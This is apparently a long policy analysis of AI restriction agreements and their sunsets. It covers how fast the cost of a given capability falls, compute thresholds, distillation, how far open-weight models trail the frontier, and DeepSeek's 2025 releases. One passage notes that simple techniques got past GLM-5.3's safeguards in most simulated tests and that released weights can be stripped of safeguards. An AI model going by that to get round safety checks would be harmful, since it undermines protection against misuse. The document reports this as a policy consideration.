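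They conclude that an agreement must restrict research as well as training, because the threshold could stay where it was if nobody found better algorithms. They also worry about sudden jumps, since a steady trend would at least give governments some warning that the agreement was becoming unstable. By one estimate, the transformer design cut compute requirements 7.2-fold in a single step, which equals about two years of ordinary progress.

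In a separate post, MIRI says it set the thresholds well below today's frontier partly because algorithms will keep improving before any agreement takes effect. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would require, so MIRI calls its numbers a gamble and expects officials to revise them.

The worry extends beyond MIRI. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a scenario in which, soon after frontier models can help make bioweapons, novices can afford to train models that do the same. It adds that this scenario depends on how fast software improves.

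### Steps that governments cannot undo

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes the case for tightening restrictions early. It lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, considers four of them reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and a state's refusal to accept inspections. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

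Nobody can make engineers forget a better training method. Models are hard to eliminate too. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and a government has no way to prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. Barnett also notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on just a few. If governments fail to prevent the training of a dangerous model, they must control every small cluster that could run it.

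Barnett doubts that governments will recognise their last chance to act, so he urges them to act before the danger is clear. He wants them to track AI chips, use export controls to keep chipmaking concentrated, require companies to report what their models can do, and steer small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning it. He says these measures cost relatively little and do not amount to a halt. But some of them keep chips and chipmaking equipment from excluded states before anyone has signed an agreement or promised a sunset.

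### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

An incumbent may want to slow diffusion even if it thinks the technology is safe in its own hands. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the AI company Anthropic, makes this argument about American policy towards China. It warns that AI could help the Chinese government automate repression and strengthen its army, and argues that democracies should set the rules for the technology.

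Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers but too few advanced chips. It says they stay close to the frontier by using smuggled chips or chips in data centres outside China, and by distilling American models from outputs they collect through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic wants Washington to close both routes through tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and foreign data centres, more money for enforcement, and penalties for unauthorised distillation. It argues that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now. In its favourable scenario for 2028, China does not match a major American advance until 2029 or 2030.

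A study that Anthropic cites estimates that stronger restrictions would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If the leader's effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, as in the earlier lag calculations, an elevenfold gap produces a lag of about 14 months, and a 24-month lag would need a gap of about 56-fold. But Anthropic expects the lead to compound, because a company with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms.

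In July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If he is right, distillation has halved the lead. But nobody can observe how Chinese laboratories would have done without it, and the estimate comes from a company that competes with them.

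The whole paper reflects that commercial interest. Chinese laboratories sell cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's products, and a crackdown on distillation would make Anthropic's harder to imitate. The paper also recommends that the government promote exports of American AI. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. All this gives an excluded state reason to ask who benefits from the remedy, though it doesn't make the paper's diagnosis wrong.

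Anthropic addresses the objection that controls will push China to invent better methods and build its own chips. It replies that algorithmic research itself needs a lot of compute, and that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began. It also cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures support a lead of several years, but they are weak evidence about a ten-year restriction, which would give China much longer to build factories.

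### Why both motives threaten the sunset

Lowering the threshold would stop an excluded state from simply waiting until a capability needs no more compute than the limit permits. If the capability needs a thousand times the permitted compute when the agreement is signed, and officials lower the limit as fast as the requirement falls, it will always need a thousand times the limit.

The safety motive also makes the incumbents less likely to lift the limit on time. If they extend it by a year and later decide that they were too cautious, they can still lift it. If they lift it too early, someone may train and release a model that nobody can recall. Diffusion adds to this fear, because more actors would then be able to train such a model. If each of n actors independently has a chance s of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

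1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If s is 1%, the total risk is about 5% with five actors and 39% with 50. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how incumbents could accept the risk from a few laboratories but find it unacceptable once many more can do the same.

A sunset tied to conditions could be delayed for the same reason. Scher and colleagues suggest strong controls on misuse and proliferation as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions they propose. The more widely AI capabilities spread, the harder that condition is to meet.

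An incumbent that wants to keep its advantage risks little by letting others train freely while it is five years ahead, but it could lose its position once the lead shrinks to six months. This motive also has no natural end. Better safety methods might eventually satisfy an incumbent that fears accidents, but Anthropic describes the competition with China as a contest without a finish line. The controls it recommends have no promised sunset, so they don't break a promise, but they show how an incumbent might reason in year ten if it saw a rival catching up.

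An excluded state may be unable to tell which motive is behind a restriction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Stan (2026) reported the hostile Chinese response in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Someone can sincerely hold both views, but a government targeted by the chip ban has little reason to treat the safety argument as separate from it.

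Suppose that V is 100 in the formula q(V − D), and that tightening cuts D, what diffusion supplies, from 70 to 40. Suppose it also cuts q, the chance that incumbents keep their word, from 0.4 to 0.1. The value of the promise then falls from 12 to 6, and the state's total expected value, D + q(V − D), falls from 82 to 46. The sunset is far from moot in this case, because the state now depends on it for 60 of the 100 instead of 30, though it has much less reason to expect incumbents to honor it.

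### When tightening fails or costs too much

Incumbents may want to keep tightening restrictions but be unable to. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Their draft already requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. If that limit had to shrink by two-thirds each year, it would reach a single chip after about two and a half years. A commenter on MIRI's post argued that a ban would be very impractical to enforce if a superintelligence could be built with 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about 27 hours.

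Lower limits on training compute would also miss some improvements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers can make a model more capable without extra training compute by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

Recent models have strengthened these doubts. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called this bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another forum user inferred that a pause could not last as long as its advocates had hoped. A third partly disagreed because Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, and the strongest may have used more.

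Strict enforcement has drawbacks even where it works. Barnett writes that if states cannot trust their monitoring, they might have to switch off their AI chips and let rivals inspect them, losing the economic benefits of running existing models. He expects resistance from AI companies and from people who have come to depend on AI. Export controls reduce sales for the incumbents' own chipmakers, but they can still hurt a rival. The Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

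If the restriction becomes too burdensome to maintain, incumbents may drop it before the promised date. Scher and colleagues imagine leaders weighing the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building it themselves. Dropping the restriction would free the excluded state, but perhaps at a bad time, since it would face incumbents that were racing again, with more chips and more experience.

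How soon incumbents reach that point depends partly on whether the restriction also slows algorithmic progress, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests it may. If an agreement cut that progress from threefold to 1.3-fold a year, the 16-chip limit would take more than ten years to shrink to a single chip. Incumbents could then keep tightening the limit throughout a ten-year term and still have a workable restriction to extend at the sunset.

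## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

The waiting times, lags and shrinking limits in the previous sections all depend on how quickly the cost of a fixed capability falls. The usual figure is threefold a year, but published estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. At the lowest rate, the state in the earlier example, with $10 million and a $1 billion target, waits about ten years. At the highest, it waits just over one year, so a ten-year sunset would come nearly nine years after the state could afford the capability.

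### How researchers measure the fall

The simplest way to measure this decline is to pick a level of performance and find the least compute anyone needed to reach it each year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for image classification. It found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a decline of about 1.7-fold a year.

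Language models are harder to compare over long periods because tests become too easy for newer models. Epoch AI's *Rosetta Stone* paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to place every model and test on one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. The tests can be linked because many models took several of the same ones.

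The next step relates a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the old level of capability with less compute, and the saving is

r = e^(Δb/k)

Estimating k requires models of different sizes that one developer trained the same way. Epoch AI used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so r is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

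Small errors in k change the result a lot because k is in the exponent. The estimated rate is 4 using the Llama 2 models alone and 20 using the Llama 3.1 models. Epoch AI distrusts the second figure but found no strong reason to reject it.

### The main estimates

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the threefold figure in *Algorithmic progress in language models* by fitting a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They looked only at pretraining and assumed that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date, which is false. According to Epoch AI, the MIT researcher Parker Whitfill objects that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Whitfill and colleagues nevertheless also estimated a threefold rate using a different model.

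MIRI's estimate of 16- to 60-fold again uses the simple method, applied separately at each level of an index of ten tests. The lower figure is the median across levels, and the higher is a weighted average (57-fold before rounding).

The higher estimate, 60-fold a year, depends heavily on one capability level. The compute needed to score at least 45 appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year, but that rate is based on six record-setting models over seven months. Without that level, and with MIRI's other weights unchanged, the average drops to about 25-fold. MIRI's own best guess for the following year was also lower, at 20-fold.

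At the other extreme, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found that efficiency grew by a factor of only 1.57 a year up to the 2025 pairing of training recipe and text collection. They trained small models with combinations of published recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
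|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | none given |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, public methods and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 (one standard deviation) |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Epoch AI, *Rosetta Stone* | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across Llama generations) |
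| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (80%, around a best guess of 20) |

Patel and Han's range is narrow because they measured their small models precisely. It provides little evidence about how well the result applies to large models.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates vary partly because of what they leave out. Ho and colleagues exclude everything after pretraining, including the training behind reasoning models. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. But higher running costs offset part of that saving. MIRI compares two Chinese models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with a tenth of the training compute, but it was more expensive to use because it wrote far more text to reach each answer.

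Distillation accounts for more of the difference. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from and needed about 3% of the training compute. The *Rosetta Stone* paper leaves out models known to come from distillation in order to measure the relationship between compute and capability in a single training run. MIRI includes them on the grounds that followers will use whatever models already exist.

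MIRI's choice fits an excluded state better, as long as the state can access a stronger model's outputs. If an agreement or a company blocks that access, the higher rates no longer apply to that state. Distillation also can't make a follower's model more capable than the best model it can learn from.

Better data may matter more than better algorithms. In Patel and Han's experiments, improved text collections gave a 12-fold gain over six years, while improved training recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with the later Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Much of that synthetic material resembles the tests used to measure progress. A state that wants help with its own tax code or a minority language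 might therefore see its costs fall more slowly than the test scores suggest.

Epoch AI guesses that, counting all stages of training, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. For a follower with access to other developers' models, something like 10 or 20 is easier to defend than 3 or 60. For a follower limited to published recipes and public data, the evidence suggests a lower factor, perhaps 2 or 3.

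### Gains that appear only at large scale

All the statistical estimates assume that an improvement benefits everybody equally. Gundlach and colleagues, whose transformer experiments were cited earlier as evidence that efficiency favours leaders, tried to calculate the total gain from its components. For a run of about 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, they attribute a 352-fold gain over 2012 methods to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. A better balance between model size and quantity of training data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributes a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is roughly 3,400-fold.

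The first two gains grow with the size of the training run. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the total gain might be only 20-fold over the whole period, less than hardware improved in a decade. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that if one invention becomes more valuable as training runs grow, an observer could mistake its rising benefit for a steady stream of new inventions.

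Poorly equipped states could still get much of the benefit, because they could train at scales far above 10¹⁶ FLOP. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, $10 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over 500 times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues find the 3,400-fold gain. A state with that budget could use nearly everything the field had learned by 2023. Even the MIRI draft's limit for training without approval, 10²² FLOP, is close to the 2023 scale.

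Later inventions may do less to lower the cost of a given capability, since some of them may help only in training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. A slowdown is also more likely because each cheaper way to reach that capability needs a smaller training run, and the next improvement then has to work at that smaller size.

How serious this is depends on why so many past gains needed scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods for large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. Under a lasting cap, they would have reason to look for methods that suit small runs instead. Nobody has tested how many such methods exist, but there are at least some, since Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that three known techniques together made a small model about 3.5 times more efficient.

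### Anthropic's compute disclosure

Most estimates of algorithmic progress rely on outsiders' guesses about how much compute companies used. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ FLOP, and Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. The 10²⁶ figure covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN relayed.

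At the rental price assumed above, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. That is a large sum for a research ministry but a small one for a national government, and it is far less than the billion-dollar training run in the earlier examples. Counting only the final run, some frontier models therefore cost no more than about 14 times what a state with $10 million could spend.

The disclosure also affects the measured rates, though not all in the same direction. If outsiders overestimate the compute behind a new frontier model, they underestimate how much its methods contributed, and progress looks slower than it was. If they overestimate the compute behind the first model to reach some level, later models appear to have reached it with a larger saving in compute than they did, and catching up looks faster than it was. Correcting one company's figures won't fully correct the rates, because its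 competitors still keep theirs secret.

Like McCandlish, Kaplan attributes much of recent progress to algorithms, but he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true because a company uses compute for much more than the final training run. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers apply from 10²⁵ FLOP instead of its earlier threshold of 10²⁶, IT之家 reported.

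### What an excluded state has to pay for

The cost figure that reaches the public is usually for the final training run alone. It counts the chip time for that run and omits earlier experiments, failed runs and staff. If the model learned from a stronger one, the figure usually omits the cost of training the stronger model too. Companies have begun to publish a little more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) treats how the company divides its compute among different uses as something the public should be able to track.

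An excluded state that wants to train its own model must pay for a final run, and the cost depends on whether it can rent chips. The $10 million run above needs five million chip-hours, so finishing it in 90 days takes about 2,300 H100s. If the state can't rent from any foreign data centre, it has to buy them. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, that would cost $72 million, not counting buildings and electricity. The state could reuse the chips, but its upfront cost would be more than seven times the advertised price of the run.

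Published estimates of falling costs also combine better methods with cheaper hardware. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips give 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, the price of training falls 4.2-fold a year. A state that cannot buy new chips gets only the threefold improvement. Estimates for the price of using a model have the same problem. MIRI cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues in which the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold once they excluded the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition among sellers.

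The experiments are where a follower saves most. Suppose that a new idea costs c to test at a realistic scale and has a probability p of working. The developer who discovers a useful method pays, on average,

c / p

while a follower who knows which idea worked pays about c. If one idea in 20 succeeds, discovery costs 20 times as much as replication. Hernandez and Brown make a related point about their own 44-fold figure. It starts only after someone had built AlexNet, so it misses the far larger improvement that made the result possible at all.

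The follower saves less if the leader keeps its results secret. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives some sense of how much a company values its secrets. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A state without that information might know that a better model exists but still have to repeat many of the leader's failed experiments.

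Repeating a leading company's experiments takes a lot of compute if the best methods look unpromising at small scale, as Josephson argues they often do. He discusses Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A university would struggle to match that, but a state that had bought 2,300 chips for its final training run could use them for such experiments in the months before the run.

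A state that wants only the capability it gave up can therefore leave most of the cost of discovery to others and pay for hardware, engineers, some tuning and one final run. If it can also distil a stronger model, the rate of algorithmic progress matters less. A saving on the scale of DistilBERT's, about 30-fold, would reduce a hundredfold shortfall to a little over threefold. Even at Patel and Han's slow rate, better public methods would close the remaining gap in under three years, compared with ten without distillation. DistilBERT was a small, early model, and the saving comes only once, so a state could not count on another 30-fold reduction later.

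## How far open-weight models trail and whether releases will continue

How much an excluded state gains by downloading models instead of training them depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the frontier and whether developers keep publishing new ones.

### How a lag is computed

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by counting the days from when a closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights private, first scored at least as high as an open-weight model to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from an index of general ability run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For example, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score.

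By 3 December the lag was 93 days. Kimi was as good as before, but 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. If s is the date when a closed model first reached the score of today's best open model, the lag on date t is

L(t) = t − s

Since s changes only when a better open model appears, the lag is shortest on release day and then grows by a day every day. If an open model is R months behind when it comes out, and the next record-setting one arrives G months later, the average lag in between is

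R + G/2

If open-weight models trail by two months on release (R) and come out four months apart (G), the lag averages four months and reaches six just before the next release. An excluded state would be using its downloaded models all year, so the average lag matters more to it than the lag on release day.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how far ahead the leader's score is. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Kimi's lag was 93 days, and it would have been the same if Fable 5.2 had scored 468.

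Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts a lag into a difference in ability. From METR's data on the length of task that AI agents can complete, it estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so at any moment they can manage tasks longer by a factor of

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would mean tasks about 4.6 times as long.

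### The main estimates

Epoch AI has estimated the lag twice with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In October 2025, it measured how long open models took to reach each score after the frontier did. The average since January 2023 was 3.5 months, which Epoch AI rounded to three, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual cases varied much more. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch GPT-4, but Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

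In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months so far that year. For each day, it measured how long ago the frontier had last been no better than the best open model available that day. This is weak evidence that the gap had grown, because the method had changed and four months lies within the earlier estimate's interval.

The May figure also depends on a lenient test for whether an open model has caught up. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as matching an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, so an open model that was probably still a little worse could pass. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

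Raschka's release-day lags for several flagship models range from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 days for Amazon Ergo, released in December 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different Artificial Analysis index and finds lags of 2.2 to 9.8 months for models that set a new open-weight record.

Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. Open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. They needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the era of AI agents. The paper concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era. But that trend rests on three cases,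 and in each case other closed models had since overtaken the model used as the target.

Extrapolating such trends has not worked well. In June, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a trend line to the date when the gap would reach zero. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. Dborin's own average gap across 18 benchmarks was flat at just under five months.

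### Tests that developers can practise for

Most of these indexes rely heavily on public tests, whose questions anyone can find online. A model's training data may include these questions, or its developer may have trained it on very similar ones. If this happens more with open models than with closed ones, public tests make the lag look shorter than it is.

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured the time from the first closed model passing a given score to the first open model passing it, usually at intervals of five percentage points. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. It had grown on both since January 2025, which contradicts the idea that the catch-up time is steadily halving.

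Contamination may not explain the whole difference. The private tests may have covered harder skills, since they included every test in the comparison's reasoning category, where open models trailed most. People who run private tests also tend to use outside hosting companies for Chinese open models to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Either problem would make 8 to 10 months an overestimate of the general lag.

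For everyday work, however, the lag could be longer than on any benchmark, because closed developers have more business customers and learn from how those customers use their models. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work. Mozilla reports that Fable led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional knowledge work. Under the standard Elo formula, Fable would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

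### Cyber skills and other differences between tasks

An average across many tests can hide how far open models trail in the skill a government most wants. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, put their lag in attacking computer systems at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025. The best open model AISI tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

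The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, however, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open model on cyber skills when it came out.

In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had a cyber lag of six to seven months, longer than the four-month average on Epoch AI's general index. AISI had warned that its own estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump in cyber skills that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

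GLM-5.3 seems to have repeated at least part of that jump. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues write in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model can build complete cyberattacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. They do not say that the two models are equally good. They work for Anthropic, which made Mythos Preview and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

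Open models trail by about as much on some harmless skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting its research on the subject, gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled.

### Distillation and models that stay private

Distillation helps explain why the lags are this short. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra thinks it has halved the American lead over China. Cloutier and colleagues expect followers to keep using it to reproduce the leaders' advances.

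A follower cannot distil a model that only its developer can use, and such models also distort estimates of the lag. Every estimate above counts from when a closed model becomes public, or when a testing group gets to evaluate it, but the developer may have finished training it long before. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, 114 days later.

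The time the leading developer holds back a model before release adds to the measured lag. If Anthropic had also held back Fable 5.1 for 114 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro's true lag on 3 December would have been 207 days, or almost seven months. Open-weight developers also delay releases, but this doesn't shorten the lag for an excluded state, which can't download a model before its release.

In the extreme case where the leading developers stopped releasing new models and used them only internally, open models would eventually match the last public closed model. The measured lag would then fall to zero, even though the real gap might be growing. Epoch AI lists unreleased models among the reasons its estimate of the lag may be too low.

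### Who releases weights and what they hold back

Several large developers now publish the weights of some models and keep better models closed. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5 as a closed model. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's servers.

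Meta published its Llama models for years, but it launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing the weights. In October it published the weights of a version called Muse Spark Open. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) described this as a reversal. But Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself. Its executive Alexandr Wang cited security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

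In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says it published the model because it wants everyone to have access to the best models and because open releases help safety research. The first reason is hard to reconcile with keeping Muse Wonder closed. Before release, Meta gave the open version additional safety training and checked it against internal risk thresholds. The licence lets many developers use the model for free but limits commercial use.

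Moonshot and Z.ai have been more consistent. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 and of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and each led the open-weight field on at least one general index. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under a licence that, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, requires some businesses with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review on Z.ai's terms before any commercial use. For almost everyone else, the licence works like an ordinary permissive one.

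A company whose model is second best may struggle to sell access to it, so it has a commercial reason to give the weights away and win users and attention. The company with the best model lacks that reason, because it would be giving away what its customers pay for. If this is what drives releases, a developer may stop releasing the weights of its best model once it takes the lead, which is when an excluded state would most want them.

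The safety argument against publishing also gets stronger as open models improve. Publication can't be undone, and AISI points out that others can remove a published model's safeguards. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Z.ai published it anyway, so a dangerous capability does not always stop a release.

The supply of open-weight models depends heavily on China. Mozilla ranked models by how much text they handled in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. Eight of the top ten had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. A change in Chinese policy, or tighter limits on the chips Chinese developers can use, could therefore affect most of the leading releases at once. Mozilla reports that Washington also debated a ban on open-weight models in 2026 but decided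 against it.

Some American open models are now available if Chinese companies stop releasing theirs. By Raschka's figures for 3 December, the best Chinese open model was 93 days behind the frontier and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Chinese companies had stopped publishing that day and nobody had downloaded their existing models, the lag would have risen from about three months to about six.

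Less frequent releases would lengthen the lag even if no developer stopped releasing models. Moonshot expects that if it loses computing power abroad, it will slow from a major release every six months to one every 12 months or more. Under the formula R + G/2, that would add at least three months to the average lag if no other developer fills the gap and each new model is as close to the frontier as before.

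### What a lag of months means for a sunset years away

Suppose a state signs a ten-year restriction and open-weight models continue to trail the frontier by ten months, the top of the recent range for private tests. The state could download the equivalent of the signing-day frontier over nine years before the sunset. If the lag were three times as long, it would wait two and a half years. The promised sunset would then be nearly worthless to a state that wants a fixed level of capability.

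Continued releases would also help a state that wants to keep up with the leaders. In year ten it would have roughly what they had released in year nine. In the earlier example, a state that trained its own models on a flat budget of $10 million was 6.8 years behind by that point. A state that downloads models stays closer because it benefits from a much larger developer's spending. If the leader's effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, as in the earlier lag calculations, a developer with half the leader's effective compute would be four months behind, and one with about a fifth would be ten months behind. Distillation probably lets open-weight developers stay this close with less effective compute.

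The state would still need hardware to run the models it downloads, though some need less than others. Meta says Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched a frontier model's performance within a year of its release.

All this assumes that releases continue. If they stop x years after signing, when the lag is L years, the state's best download in year ten will be behind the leaders by

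L + (10 − x)

If open-weight models trail the frontier by six months and releases stop after two years, the best open model will be 8.5 years behind at the end of a ten-year term. By the time releases stopped, a state would already have a model as good as the frontier on signing day, which may be all it wanted, but it could keep up only if releases continued for the whole term. If there were a 10% chance each year that useful releases would end for good (an invented figure), the chance of their continuing would be 90% for the first year but only 35% for all ten.

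Signing an agreement to restrict AI could itself end open-weight releases. The lags of open-weight models come from a period when their developers could train large models, query the leading developers' products and publish the results. An agreement could remove any of those freedoms, and some drafts would ban publication outright.

A cap on training could interrupt the supply of open-weight models even without a ban on publishing them. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026 that was behind the frontier at the time. That is almost six times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the MIRI draft, so that agreement would have prohibited its training. If algorithms improved threefold a year and officials left the limit unchanged, developers could train a model as good as Kimi K2.5 within the limit after about 1.6 years. Matching the best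 models that existed when the agreement was signed would take longer, and the lag measured before the agreement does not indicate how much longer.

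## What DeepSeek's 2025 releases showed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics and programming. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% after the release attracted wide attention. The release also helps test two of the positions set out earlier. If the spread of capabilities eliminates leads, DeepSeek or another follower should have stayed level with the frontier from then on. If leaders instead stay ahead as costs fall, the gap should have narrowed for a while and then widened again as the leaders applied the same methods with more chips.

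### The two models

DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is V3's base model with an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which turned it into a reasoning model. Anyone could download the weights of both. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which permits commercial use and modification.

DeepSeek (2025) said in its release notice that R1 performed on par with o1. The percentage scores below come from *DeepSeek-R1*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek.

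| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
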